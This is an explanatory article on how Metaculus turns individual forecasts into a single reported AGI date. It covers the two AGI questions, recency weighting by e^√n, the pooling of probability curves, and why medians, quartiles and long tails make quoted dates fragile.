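# How Metaculus turns individual forecasts into a reported AGI date

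## What a reported Metaculus AGI date is

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and receive scores for accuracy once the outcomes are clear. Two of its questions are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's, though definitions vary. Journalists and researchers often quote the dates Metaculus shows for these questions. Metaculus computes each date from the forecasts of well over a thousand people, using rules it chose, and other rules could give a different date from the same forecasts.

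The year 2033 in the headline of TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) matches a date of this kind. According to the article, Metaculus gave a 25% probability of AGI by 2029 and a 50% probability by 2033, based on nearly 2,000 contributors. Those figures fit the Metaculus question on the "first general AI system", which showed a date of June 2033 in late October 2025.

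Each contributor drew a curve that spread probability over the coming years. Metaculus combined each person's latest curve into a single curve, the pooled distribution, giving more weight to the recent ones. It then took the date by which the pooled curve gave the event a 50% chance of happening. TechBullion reported only the year, and in its opening lines called 2033 the "median expert estimate". The figure is a median, but "expert" is wrong, at least for Metaculus, because the site is open to anyone, as The Decoder noted in an earlier article on the same forecasts.

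### Metaculus and its forecasters

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus, which is now a public benefit corporation. Its users forecast on elections, epidemics, wars and technology as well as AI. In a review of its recent work, Metaculus (2025) reported more than 17,000 registrations for a single contest, held with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. It also reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used aggregate probabilities in its outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season. The AGI forecasts come from a much smaller group, the users who chose to answer those questions.

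Forecasters on Metaculus state their probabilities directly, and the site combines them by a formula. News reports sometimes call Metaculus a prediction market, but in a prediction market people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a share serves as the probability. In a market, an opinion's influence on the AGI date depends on how much money (real or virtual) somebody puts behind it, while on Metaculus it depends on a rule that the operator wrote. A confident Metaculus forecaster can draw a narrower curve but can't stake more, as a trader could. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money market that copies one of the two Metaculus questions and its criteria.

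Metaculus requires questions that can later be settled against the facts, and it records how accurate each forecaster has been. An opinion poll, by contrast, can ask questions with no correct answer, such as how worried people are about the environment. Metaculus argues that the combined forecast is more trustworthy than an individual one because people have different information and different biases, which tend to cancel out as long as the whole group isn't biased in the same direction. If nearly everyone who forecasts on AGI leans too early, or too late, reweighting their forecasts will not fix the error.

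### How a person forecasts a date

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster gives one number, such as 30%. Metaculus calls a question about when something will happen a date range question, shortened here to "date question". On a date question, a forecaster gives a probability distribution, which is how likely they think each possible date is, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. For example, a forecaster might put 25% on the event happening before 2030, 25% on 2030 to 2034, 25% on 2035 to 2049, and 25% on 2050 or later.

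Three dates summarise this forecast. The probability that the event will have happened reaches 25% at the start of 2030 (the lower quartile), 50% at the start of 2035 (the median) and 75% at the start of 2050 (the upper quartile). The span from the start of 2030 to the start of 2050 is the interquartile range, and the forecaster gives even odds that the event will happen within it.

The median doesn't change when probability already after it moves even later, which matters a good deal for AGI dates. Suppose the forecaster moves the last 25% from the 2050s to the 2150s. The median stays at 2035 because half of the probability still lies on either side of it. The mean, which averages all the possible dates weighted by their probabilities, would move later by about 25 years. Someone who thinks AGI may be centuries away therefore shifts a mean much more than a median.

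Forecasters set these percentages with sliders below a graph rather than typing them in. A square slider moves the peak of the curve, and round ones change its shape. A forecaster who has two scenarios in mind, such as a breakthrough within five years or a long stall, can add a second hump and set how much weight it gets. The curve can have up to five humps, each a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve). The forecaster can also switch to a cumulative view, which shows the chance that the event will have happened by any given date. The median is easiest to find in this view because it is the date at which the line crosses 50%.

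The graph covers a limited range of dates, so many questions have an open upper bound, which lets forecasters put probability on dates after the range ends. In August 2025, the summary table for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 1.4% of the pooled probability after 2199.

A table below the graph lists the forecaster's own median and quartiles next to those of the Community Prediction, Metaculus's standard public aggregate. Metaculus hides the aggregate for a while when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest, and users can choose to keep it hidden. By default, though, anyone who has come to the AGI questions since the opening period could see the aggregate while making their own forecast, so the 1,900 forecasts should not be treated as 1,900 independent estimates.

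Forecasters can change their forecast while the question is open. They can also reaffirm it, which records the same forecast under a new date, or withdraw it. A person's latest forecast is their standing forecast unless they have withdrawn it, and only standing forecasts enter the current aggregate.

Accuracy is easiest to measure on yes-or-no questions, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% always scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 over many questions is worse than answering 50% every time. The AGI questions can't be scored yet because they have no outcome, so any evidence that one way of combining forecasts is more accurate than another has to come from other questions.

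### The two AGI questions

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which opened on 18 January 2020, Anthony (2020) asked when a single AI system would be able to do four things. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises them: passing a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize; scoring at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of multiple-choice problems that require world knowledge; reaching the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions test, from images of the pages; and exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play. A typical college-educated person should find all four easy.

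The question on the "first general AI system" followed on 23 August 2020 and sets a higher bar, with tasks that at least some humans can complete. One is a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, so it needs robotics as well as software.

"AGI" appears in neither title. The press uses the term for both questions, and the choice between them alone moves the date by about three years, as the values that Metaculus showed in 2026, some time after the middle of May, make plain:

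| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 18 January 2020 | 23 August 2020 |
| Closes | 1 January 2200 | 24 December 2199 |
| Forecasters | about 1,800 | about 1,900 |
| Lower quartile | 23 September 2026 | 26 March 2028 |
| Median date | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Upper quartile | 1 November 2029 | October 2036 |

Both distributions are skewed towards later dates. For the first general AI system, the lower quartile is a little over two and a half years before the median, and the upper quartile is almost six years after it. The exact day in "8 November 2030" is a by-product of the calculation. The true date is as likely to fall outside the eight and a half years between the quartiles as inside them, so the day and month carry almost no information.

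For weakly general AI, the pooled distribution puts a quarter of its probability on dates up to 23 September 2026, and some of that quarter probably lies on dates that had already passed when Metaculus showed the figures. This is not necessarily an error, because Metaculus asks when the criteria are met and may settle the question later, so a forecaster can reasonably believe that an existing system would already qualify. But the same pattern would appear if many people had entered their forecasts years ago and never updated them.

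### Four choices behind one date

An aggregate depends on which forecasts are included and how they are combined. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80% on a yes-or-no question, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%. The Community Prediction is the middle value, 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts, although neither Alex nor Cedar has changed their mind.

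The aggregate depends first on whose forecasts count. Metaculus excludes forecasts by bots unless a user chooses to include them, and it excludes people who have withdrawn. On questions that stay open until the end of the next century, it is harder to decide whether to count people who neither withdraw nor return.

The middle value also depends on how much each forecast counts. Cedar joined last, so if the newest forecast counted three times and the others once, Cedar would have three of the five votes and the middle value would be 20% instead of 60%. The Community Prediction also favours newer forecasts, using a formula that raises the weight step by step with the order of submission. Until November 2024, Metaculus also ran a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted people by their past performance.

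The result also depends on how the forecasts are combined. With the same people and equal weights, the three original forecasts have an average of 53% but a median of 60%. Date questions leave more room for such differences because the site has to merge whole probability curves rather than single numbers.

The last choice is which summary of the forecast to show. In October 2025 the page for weakly general AI gave a single "Current estimate" of 17 October 2027, whereas the site's list of questions puts the quartiles in brackets after the median. Manifold displays an expected year, which is a mean, so its figure of about 2036 for the first general AI system is not comparable with a Metaculus median (its traders are also different people). Articles tend to drop the range, and sometimes the probability too. In 2023 The Decoder reported that Metaculus "currently predicts" a weak human-like AI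 in January 2026. The question was still open after that month, but this is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, since a median date leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later. From the same forecast in the table above, a writer could report a 25% chance of the first general AI system by March 2028, a 50% chance by November 2030, or a 25% chance that it will still not exist in October 2036.

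## How the Community Prediction weights recent forecasts

Metaculus weights forecasts by recency as a compromise between making the Community Prediction respond to large shifts in opinion and keeping it "fairly insensitive to outliers". The question on the first general AI system opened in August 2020, so a standing forecast on it can be older than every leading AI system in use today. If all forecasts counted equally, hundreds of people would have to update theirs before the date moved much, but if only the last few counted, a single unusual forecast would make the date jump.

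### The formula

Metaculus numbers the standing forecasts, one per person, in the order in which they came in. The oldest is number 1 and the newest is number N. Forecast number n then gets a weight in proportion to

w(n) = e^√n

where e is about 2.718. On a yes-or-no question, the Community Prediction is the weighted median. To find it, list the forecasts from lowest to highest, add up their weights along the way, and stop at the forecast where the running total reaches half. On a date question, Metaculus applies the weights to whole probability curves when it pools them.

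When a forecaster updates, their new forecast replaces the old one and takes the top position, N. Every forecast that was above the old one moves down one place. When someone forecasts for the first time, N increases by one and the existing forecasts keep their numbers, but each has a smaller share of the total weight.

If Alex (80%), Bailey (60%) and Cedar (20%) forecast in that order, their weights are e^1 ≈ 2.72, e^1.41 ≈ 4.11 and e^1.73 ≈ 5.65, which are 22%, 33% and 45% of the total. Cedar's forecast counts about twice as much as Alex's. The weighted median is the forecast at which the total weight, added up from the lowest forecast, passes half. Cedar's 45% of the weight is less than half, and adding Bailey's 33% takes the total past it, so the weighted median is Bailey's forecast of 60%, the same as the ordinary median.

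After Bailey withdraws, the formula gives Cedar 60% of the weight and Alex 40%, so a strict weighted median would be 20%. Metaculus's example gives 50%. Either the example leaves the weights out for simplicity or the site doesn't apply them to so few forecasts. The difference hardly matters on questions with hundreds of forecasters.

*Metaculus Is Open Source* (christian, 2024) announced in October 2024 that Metaculus had rewritten its platform and opened the code to outside contributors. The code is in a public repository, where anyone can check whether the live site follows the published formula. All the weight shares below are calculated from that formula and would be wrong if the code departed from it.

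Metaculus doesn't date the rule in its FAQ or list earlier versions, so it is unclear whether the site has used these weights since its launch in 2015. But forecasters were quoting the current formula well before the 2024 rewrite, so a change of formula is unlikely to explain the more recent movements in the AGI dates.

### Why about √N people can move the aggregate

According to Metaculus, roughly √N forecasters have to make or update a forecast to substantially change the Community Prediction on a question with N forecasters. For 1,900 forecasters, that is about 44 people. This number follows from how quickly the weights decrease from the newest forecast to older ones.

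Take the forecast k places below the newest one. Its number is N − k, so its weight relative to the newest is

e^√(N−k) / e^√N = e^−(√N − √(N−k))

The difference between the two square roots equals k divided by their sum:

√N − √(N−k) = k / (√N + √(N−k))

If k is small compared with N, both roots in the denominator are close to √N, and the difference is about k/(2√N). The relative weight is then about e^(−k/(2√N)), so it falls by a factor of e, to about 37% of its previous value, every 2√N places. With 1,900 forecasters, this happens about every 87 places.

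Adding up these shrinking weights gives a total of about 2√N times the weight of the newest forecast, and the newest k forecasts together hold a share of about

1 − e^−k/(2√N)

Setting k = √N gives a share of 1 − e^−½, so when √N people change their forecasts, which Metaculus calls substantial, they hold about 39% of the weight. Holding half the weight takes 2 ln 2 × √N people, or about 1.39√N.

The aggregate also moves further when returning forecasters disagree more with everyone else. Suppose the pooled chance of AGI by 2030 is 50%, and 44 people whose old forecasts had almost no weight return and enter 80%. In a recency-weighted average, the chance rises to about 62%. With equal weights, it would rise by less than one percentage point. If the 44 entered 50% instead, neither average would change.

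The 44 forecasts must also come from different people, since someone who updates 44 times still has only one standing forecast. Updating often keeps that forecast among the most recent, but can't give it more weight than the single newest forecast gets.

The square root in the exponent is what keeps that weight small. If the weights were e^n instead of e^√n, the newest forecast would hold 63% of the total however many people had forecast, and the Community Prediction would be close to a report of the last visitor's opinion. Weights proportional to n itself would favour new forecasts only mildly. For 1,900 forecasters the possibilities compare as follows:

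| Weight of forecast n | Share of the newest forecast | Newest forecasts needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.05% | 950 |
| Proportional to n | 0.1% | 557 |
| Proportional to e^√n (Metaculus) | 1.2% | 59 |
| Proportional to e^n | 63% | 1 |

Metaculus could have picked other formulas between the extremes. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 59 people to 30 or 200, and whether recency weights improve accuracy would have to be tested on questions with known outcomes.

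### The weights on a question with 1,900 forecasters

The approximation above is least accurate far from the top, but summing the 1,900 weights directly avoids the problem:

| Group | Share of the weight | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Newest forecast | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| Newest 44 | 41% | 2.3% |
| Newest 59 | 50% | 3.1% |
| Newest 190 | 90% | 10% |
| Oldest 1,500 | 0.7% | 79% |
| Oldest 950 | 0.0002% | 50% |

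The newest forecast alone outweighs the oldest 1,500 combined. The older half of the forecasts has about two millionths of the total weight, so if all 950 of them had put AGI in 2150, or in 2027, the reported date would be the same to within a rounding error. The newest tenth has nine tenths of the weight. The "1,900 forecasters" shown next to an AGI date is a correct count of people with standing forecasts, but a reader who sees it will probably imagine that the date reflects a much broader consensus than it does.

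On questions with fewer forecasters, the weight is spread over a larger fraction of them. With 298 people, the newest 22 hold about half the weight, which is 7% of the group instead of 3%. With 100 people, the newest 12 or 13 hold about half. The number needed for half the weight grows with the square root of N, so a question with four times as many forecasters needs only twice as many people to move its prediction.

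Old forecasts with practically no weight still make the reported date slower to change, because they count towards N and so affect how Metaculus distributes weight among the rest. Suppose the oldest 950 people all withdrew. They held only two millionths of the weight, but Metaculus would renumber the remaining forecasts from 1 to 950, and the weights would fall off faster among the newest forecasts. The newest 59 would go from 50% of the weight to 63%, and the newest 41 would be enough for half.

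### Order of submission and calendar time

Metaculus weights forecasts by the order in which people made them and ignores how long ago that was. If nobody adds or updates a forecast on a question for a year, the weights don't change. The newest forecast, now a year old, still has 1.2% of the weight, and some of the 59 forecasts that together hold half the weight may be much older.

Old forecasts therefore lose weight faster when more people are making or updating forecasts. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, half the weight passes to new forecasts in about three weeks if 20 different people a week make or update a forecast, but it takes a year if only five people a month do. The pace can also change on a single question. A major AI release might bring in 60 people in two days, after which the date would mostly reflect what people thought in those two days. If few people forecast after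 that, these first reactions would continue to hold half the weight for months.

Metaculus could instead weight forecasts by calendar time, for instance by halving each forecast's weight for every month of its age. During a quiet year, all the weights would shrink together and the shares would stay the same, but the first few people to return would then have nearly all the weight. After twelve months without activity, a single new forecast would count 4,096 times as much as one from the start of the year. Under the e^√n rule, one person who returns after a quiet year still gets only about 1.2% of the total weight. Ranking forecasts by order prevents one new forecast from dominating the aggregate, but it also lets the aggregate become out of date without any visible sign.

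This weighting makes it less likely that forecasts abandoned years ago explain why the pooled distribution for weakly general AI put a quarter of its probability on dates up to 23 September 2026. With about 1,800 forecasters, the oldest 1,000 forecasts together have less than 0.01% of the weight, too little to account for this. Old forecasts could matter only if some were still among the newest two hundred or so, which would mean that few people had forecast since.

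The recency weighting is based on when someone submitted a forecast, which may be long after they last thought about the question. Metaculus has a button in its question feeds for reaffirming a forecast. Using it makes sense for someone who has reconsidered the question and reached the same answer, since their opinion is current, but clicking it out of habit has the same effect on the aggregate.

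Reaffirmation can move the date without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the people with the oldest forecasts on a question mostly expect AGI later than recent forecasters do. If 60 of them reaffirmed on the same day, their forecasts would go from almost no weight to half of the total, and the date would move later. An observer who saw only the date would probably conclude that forecasters had become more sceptical. The date could also move earlier after news that mainly attracts people who already expected AGI soon.

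### What the weights do in practice

The effect of recency weighting on any open or resolved question can be measured by comparing the weighted and unweighted aggregates of the same forecasts. *MetaculR_aggregated_forecasts*, a documentation page for an R package that works with Metaculus data, defines both versions of the median and mean. In a worked example for the package, on a single yes-or-no question, the median was 71% with recency weights and 76.5% without them, and the mean was 72.4% with them and 76.6% without. Recent forecasts on that question were evidently lower than earlier ones, so weighting reduced the median by 5.5 percentage points and the mean by 4.2. One example isn't enough to establish the typical size of the effect or its size for AGI dates.

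Single forecasters usually have little influence on the Community Prediction. In *Analysing Individual Contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction*, nikos (2023) essentially recomputed the prediction for yes-or-no questions without each user in turn and compared the Brier scores. More than 90% of the contributions changed the score by no more than 2%. On some questions with over 100 forecasters, though, one person made the score 5% to 10% better or worse. This fits the weights fairly well, since the newest of 100 forecasts has about 5% of the total weight, compared with 1.2% for the newest of 1,900.

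Part of this influence comes from the median. A recency-weighted median "can be a bit jumpy", as nikos, who worked for Metaculus, pointed out. If there is a gap between the forecasts just below and just above the middle, a small change in the weights can move the median across it. But a forecast far from the rest has no more effect than one slightly beyond the middle on the same side. The weights also limit how much any newcomer counts.

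The analysis found that people who simply entered the current Community Prediction could change its score by more than 10%. This is probably because their forecasts add weight at the current value, so the median moves more slowly when later forecasters disagree. On the AGI questions, where visitors can see the aggregate by default, a run of people who stay close to the displayed curve could have a similar effect. Their forecasts would get the most weight because they were the most recent, which would reduce the weight of earlier forecasts from people who had reached their own view. The date would then look stable partly because people had copied it.

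### A small group of recent visitors

The price of a responsive aggregate is that few people determine it. Statisticians have a measure for this, the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,900 forecasters under the e^√n rule it comes to about 168. If the forecasts were independent, their weighted average would have as much random error as an unweighted average of 168 forecasts, which is more than three times the error of an unweighted average of all 1,900. (Since they are not independent, the true loss is hard to calculate.)

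A random sample of 168 Metaculus forecasters would still give a respectable average, but these people choose when to update, and their reasons may be connected with what they believe. Someone who follows AI closely has more occasion to update than someone who decided in 2021 that AGI was a century away and saw no reason to look again. The second person might be right and might still hold the same opinion, but unless they reaffirm it, their forecast moves down the list until it has practically no weight.

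Giving recent forecasts more weight can reasonably be defended, because people who return to a question have probably seen newer evidence, and Metaculus can't tell a settled opinion from an abandoned one unless the forecaster does something. An analysis by nikos offers some indirect support. The average contribution to the Community Prediction improved its score slightly, while the average user made it slightly worse, which suggests that frequent forecasters accounted for much of the improvement. Users who had forecast on at least 100 questions made small improvements on average. But nikos called the analysis exploratory, and being active across the site is different from having recently visited a particular question. The analysis also covered questions whose outcomes were known, so forecasters could learn from results in a way that nobody yet can on AGI.

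It is also unclear whether the selection moves the AGI dates earlier or later. Enthusiasts may return after impressive demonstrations and sceptics after disappointing ones, while regular visitors in both groups may update on a schedule regardless of the news. The formula determines how much weight recent visitors get, but learning their opinions requires the record of who forecast and when.

### Bots

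Metaculus excludes bots by default, which matters more under recency weighting than it would if all forecasts counted equally. An automated forecaster can easily update every hour, so its forecast could stay among the most recent indefinitely, while few people would bother to update that often. When an aggregate does include bots, Metaculus shows an "Include Bots" label in the sidebar.

For example, if 60 bots each made a forecast on a question with 1,900 human forecasters, they would make up 3% of the forecasters but have half the weight. They would keep roughly that share as long as they updated more often than the humans. An AGI date taken from a view that includes bots could therefore reflect mostly the bots' forecasts. The default presumably doesn't exclude forecasts that a person gets from a language model and enters by hand, and these would go to the top of the list like any other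 new forecast.

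## From many distributions to one date

On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus can sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and take the weighted median. Probability curves can't be sorted this way, because one person may give AGI a higher chance than another by 2030 but a lower chance by 2060. Metaculus therefore has to merge the curves some other way before it can read off a date.

Metaculus' public descriptions mostly don't explain how it combines many distributions into one date. Its *FAQ* describes the Community Prediction as based on "the median of user forecasts weighted by recency", and Metaculus called it a "time-weighted median" in a post about its AI forecasts. Neither text treats date questions separately. The wording suits yes-or-no questions, which came first. Users could not forecast numbers or dates until December 31, 2016, when Metaculus introduced probability distributions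 in a post called *Me-calculus*.

The most likely rule for date questions is a weighted average of the curves. Metaculus has at times given the weighted median as its rule for binary (yes-or-no) questions, and specifying binary questions would be odd if the rule applied to every kind. Metaculus also writes in its FAQ that the Community Prediction on grouped questions is "a median or a weighted aggregate", apparently depending on the type of question. An older version of the rule combined the weighted predictions into one community distribution, though that could also mean the spread of percentages on a yes-or-no question. This evidence isn't conclusive, but the code that Metaculus has published should settle the matter. The dates calculated below would change if the site did something other than averaging.

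### Averaging the curves

To average the curves, pick a date, take each forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by then, multiply it by that person's share of the weight, and add up the results. Doing this for every date t gives the pooled distribution:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + w_N F_N(t)

Here F₁ to F_N are the forecasters' cumulative curves and w₁ to w_N are the recency weights, scaled to add up to 1. The median date is the date m at which F(m) = 50%.

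Suppose forecasters fall into two groups, and everyone within a group agrees. Group A expects AGI soon, while Group B expects it much later and puts the chance at 55% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

| AGI by | Group A | Group B | Pooled, equal weights | Pooled, 70% on A | Pooled, 30% on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 29.5% | 15.5% |
| 2030 | 60% | 10% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| 2035 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 62% | 38% |
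| 2040 | 90% | 35% | 62.5% | 73.5% | 51.5% |

With equal weights, the pooled chance reaches 50% in 2035. With 70% of the weight on group A, it is 45% in 2030 and 62% in 2035, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 2031.5. With 30% on group A, the line crosses 50% at about 2039.4.

A different method would be to ask each person for their own median date and take the weighted median of those dates. Group A's median is 2029 and group B's is 2047.5, and there is nothing in between, so whichever group has more than half the weight supplies the answer:

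| Weight on group A | Median of the pooled curve | Weighted median of personal medians |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2031.5 | 2029 |
| 60% | 2033.1 | 2029 |
| 51% | 2034.8 | 2029 |
| 49% | 2035.2 | 2047.5 |
| 40% | 2037.3 | 2047.5 |
| 30% | 2039.4 | 2047.5 |

When the weight on group A falls from 51% to 49%, the median of personal medians jumps by 18.5 years, while the pooled median moves by less than half a year. When the weight falls from 70% to 51%, the median of medians doesn't change, but the pooled median shifts later by more than three years. This is because the pooled curve uses each person's whole forecast, while the median of medians uses only which side of the middle each person is on, not how confident they are.

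These two methods are more closely related than they look, which is why the vague wording in the FAQ matters. Suppose Metaculus took the weighted median of everyone's probabilities separately for each date, as it does on a yes-or-no question. The result would be a valid curve that reaches 50% on the date by which half the weight belongs to people who give AGI at least a 50% chance. That date is exactly the weighted median of all forecasters' personal medians. So if "median of user forecasts" were literally true of date questions, the AGI dates could make the 18-year jumps shown in the right-hand column.

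The choice also affects comparisons between questions. If group A has 60% of the weight and both groups forecast whether AGI will arrive by 2035, a yes-or-no question gives a Community Prediction of 80%, which is group A's figure. The pooled curve from a date question would put the chance at 56%, even with the same people holding the same opinions. When a Metaculus percentage seems to contradict a Metaculus date, the cause may be the different pooling rules rather than any real disagreement.

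Forecasts can also be pooled by averaging the dates instead of the probabilities. With equal weights, this would put the median halfway between 2029 and 2047.5, a little after the start of 2038. Another method is to convert each probability to odds (80% is 4 to 1), multiply the odds together, and take the root. In the example, this also gives a median of 2035, because 80% and 20% are equally far from 50%, but the curve around it is narrower, with a 16% chance by 2028 compared with 22.5% from averaging the probabilities.

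### How far a change in opinion moves the date

A small change in the pooled probability moves the median date by that change divided by the yearly probability at the median, which is the number of percentage points the cumulative curve gains per year at that point. Suppose the pooled chance goes up by a small amount δ for all dates near the median m. The new curve reaches 50% where the old one had only reached 50% − δ. If the curve gains f(m) per year, it needed δ/f(m) years to climb from there to 50%, so the median comes earlier by about

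δ / f(m)

In the two-group example with equal weights, the pooled chance rises from 35% to 50% between 2030 and 2035, or three points a year, so one extra percentage point makes the median a third of a year earlier. If ten percent of the weight moves from group B to group A, the pooled chance of AGI by 2035 rises by a tenth of the 60-point gap between them, or six points. The rule gives a shift of two years, to 2033, and the exact answer in the table is 2033.1. If the two groups had given the same chance of AGI by 2035, no reweighting would have moved the median, however much they disagreed about 2028 or 2100.

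Metaculus doesn't publish the slope at the median, but it can be estimated roughly from the quartiles. In the 2026 figures, the pooled curve for the first general AI system climbs 25 points in the 2.6 years before the median and another 25 in the almost six years after it, or about 9.5 points a year before the median and 4.2 after. If the curve flattens steadily between the quartiles, the slope at the median lies between those two rates, and a change of one percentage point moves the median date by between five weeks and three months. For weakly general AI, where the quartiles are much closer together, one point moves it by only about two to four weeks. The same change in forecasters' probabilities therefore moves the date much further on the harder question.

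With recency weights, a few people can produce a change of that size. The newest of 1,900 forecasts has about 1.2% of the weight. If a newcomer is certain that the first general AI system will come before the current median date, their forecast adds 1.2% of the remaining 50 points, or about 0.6 points, to the pooled chance of arrival by that date. This moves the median three to eight weeks earlier. In the example of recency weighting, 44 returning forecasters lifted a pooled chance from 50% to 62%. The same rise here would move the median date more than a year earlier.

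Longterm Wiki, a reference site, keeps copies of the web pages it cites. Its February 2026 copy of the general AI question shows a date of April 2033. Its copy of the list of questions, also from early 2026, shows August 2032 for the same question, with the same count of 650 comments. At the slopes above, a change of only about three to six percentage points in the pooled chance moves the date by eight months, a shift that would sound like news in a headline about AGI forecasts.

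### Disagreement and uncertainty look the same

*Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025), a survey of prediction markets and Metaculus questions, reported a date for general AI of around the middle of 2030, with quartiles of December 2026 and March 2039 "for the individual predictions". That description is wrong for a pooled curve, whose quartiles also reflect the uncertainty within each person's forecast. If a thousand people all submitted the same broad curve with those quartiles, the pooled curve would have them too, even though every personal median would be identical. The pooled curve would be exactly the same if each person were instead certain of a single date and those dates were spread to match it.

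Real forecasts mix the two cases. For an average of curves there is an exact formula in terms of the variance, a standard measure of spread:

variance of the pooled curve = average variance of the individual curves + variance of the individual means

The spread of the pooled curve reflects both how unsure individual forecasters are and how much they disagree with each other. Nobody can separate the two without the individual forecasts, so an interquartile range of twelve years is compatible with near-unanimity and with strong disagreement.

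In the two-group example, the groups disagree so much that the pooled median of 2035, the date an article would quote, represents almost nobody's forecast. Group A gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving by late 2033, while Group B doesn't reach 25% until the second half of 2036. The median falls between those dates, outside the middle half of both groups' forecasts.

A graph of a pooled forecast often doesn't show two humps, even when the forecasters fall into two groups. Here the pooled curve rises by about six percentage points a year from 2028 to 2030, three a year in the early 2030s and two and a half a year in the late 2030s. Group B's forecast is too spread out to form its own hump, so the smooth decline in yearly gains looks like the forecast of a single group with a long tail.

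Averaging protects the date from jumping only if some probability lies between the camps. If group A put everything before 2030 and group B everything after 2045, the pooled curve would be flat for fifteen years. Reducing A's share of the weight from 51% to 49% would then move the median from just before 2030 to just after 2045. This risk is visible in the sensitivity rule, because the yearly probability in the denominator falls towards zero. The saved AGI figures don't suggest such a clean split, though an uncertain minority like group B would be hard to detect.

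### The long tail

The 2026 figures skew towards later dates, and so do older ones. Copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) give the quartiles and, for most of 2024 and 2025, the share of the pooled probability that falls after the end of the question's range. The copy of the general AI page with 1,421 forecasters is older than the one with 1,437, which Metaculus was showing in December 2024. For weakly general AI, the copies with the fewest forecasters are two undated ones with 1,516 and 1,523, followed by a December 2024 copy with 1,554.

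| Question and number of forecasters | Lower quartile | Median date | Upper quartile | After the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI, 1,421 | June 2027 | November 2031 | April 2042 | 2.3% |
| General AI, 1,437 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 2.7% |
| General AI, 1,499 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 1.7% |
| Weakly general AI, 1,516 | December 2025 | November 2027 | June 2032 | 1.8% |
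| Weakly general AI, 1,523 | December 2025 | October 2027 | March 2032 | 2.0% |
| Weakly general AI, 1,554 | September 2025 | December 2026 | October 2029 | 1.0% |
| Weakly general AI, 1,663 | December 2025 | May 2027 | May 2030 | 1.5% |

All seven rows are skewed toward later dates by a similar amount, even though the dates themselves vary considerably. In each row, the gap between the median and the upper quartile is 2.3 to 2.5 times as long as the gap between the lower quartile and the median. The ratio is also 2.3 for both questions in the 2026 figures. A journalist who has only the median and the lower quartile could estimate the upper quartile fairly well by multiplying the gap between them by about 2.4 and adding the result to the median.

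Forecasters as a group seem to be uncertain about the wait for AGI by a factor rather than by a fixed number of years, which may explain the pattern. In the December 2024 figures for general AI, counted from the middle of that month, the lower quartile was 2.6 years away, the median 7.0 years and the upper quartile 18.3. Each wait is about 2.6 or 2.7 times the one before.

A curve that is symmetric in this multiplicative sense is called lognormal, and for such a curve the other usual summaries follow from the quartiles. The mode is the single most likely date, where the curve of yearly probability peaks. If M is the median wait and σ measures the spread on the logarithmic scale, then

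mode = M × e^(−σ²)

mean = M × e^(σ²/2)

With quartiles at 2.6 and 18.3 years, σ is about 1.45, which puts the mode at 0.9 years, the median at 7.0 and the mean at about 20. So from one pooled curve on one day in December 2024, someone could report that AGI was most likely to arrive in late 2025, that it had an even chance of arriving by the start of 2032, or that its expected arrival date was around 2045. These figures are rough, especially the mode, because the quartiles only loosely constrain the exact shape of the peak. The mean is probably too early, if anything, because a lognormal curve with these quartiles would have only 1.3% of its probability after 2199, and Metaculus showed 2.7%.

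All three dates are valid answers to different questions, but the median is the easiest to defend for most purposes. Redrawing the graph with a logarithmic time axis moves the peak, because the same probability is spread over a different width, but no such stretching changes the median. Metaculus scores forecasters on the probability they assigned to the value that actually occurred, not on their medians. As it explained when it introduced these questions, forecasters earn more points the more probability they assigned to that value, and they have a fixed amount to distribute. This gives them an incentive to get the whole curve right, and the site extracts the quoted date from it afterwards.

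### Probability after 2199

An open upper bound lets a date question resolve as later than the last date in its range. Metaculus gives the example of a question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly. The booster had not flown by 29 March 2022, when the range ended, so the question resolved as later than that. With a closed upper bound, forecasters would have had to put all their probability inside the range, even if they thought the launch might come later.

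The AGI questions end so far in the future that the leftover share is small, from 1.0% to 2.7% in the table above. It combines everyone's probability on 2250, on the year 3000 and on never. Like the rest of the curve, it is a weighted average, so a share of 2.7% could mean that nearly everybody allows a small chance of AGI taking centuries, or that people with 2.7% of the weight are sure it will never exist while the others put no probability beyond the question's end date.

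Some of the probability at the late edge may not reflect any forecaster's opinion. On the weakly general AI question, the saved pages also show between 0.1% and 0.4% of the pooled probability on dates before March 2020, which had passed years earlier without any such system. A few careless forecasts could explain this. The sliders could too, because they produce bell-shaped curves that get thinner towards the edges without ever reaching zero. The same presumably happens at the late edge.

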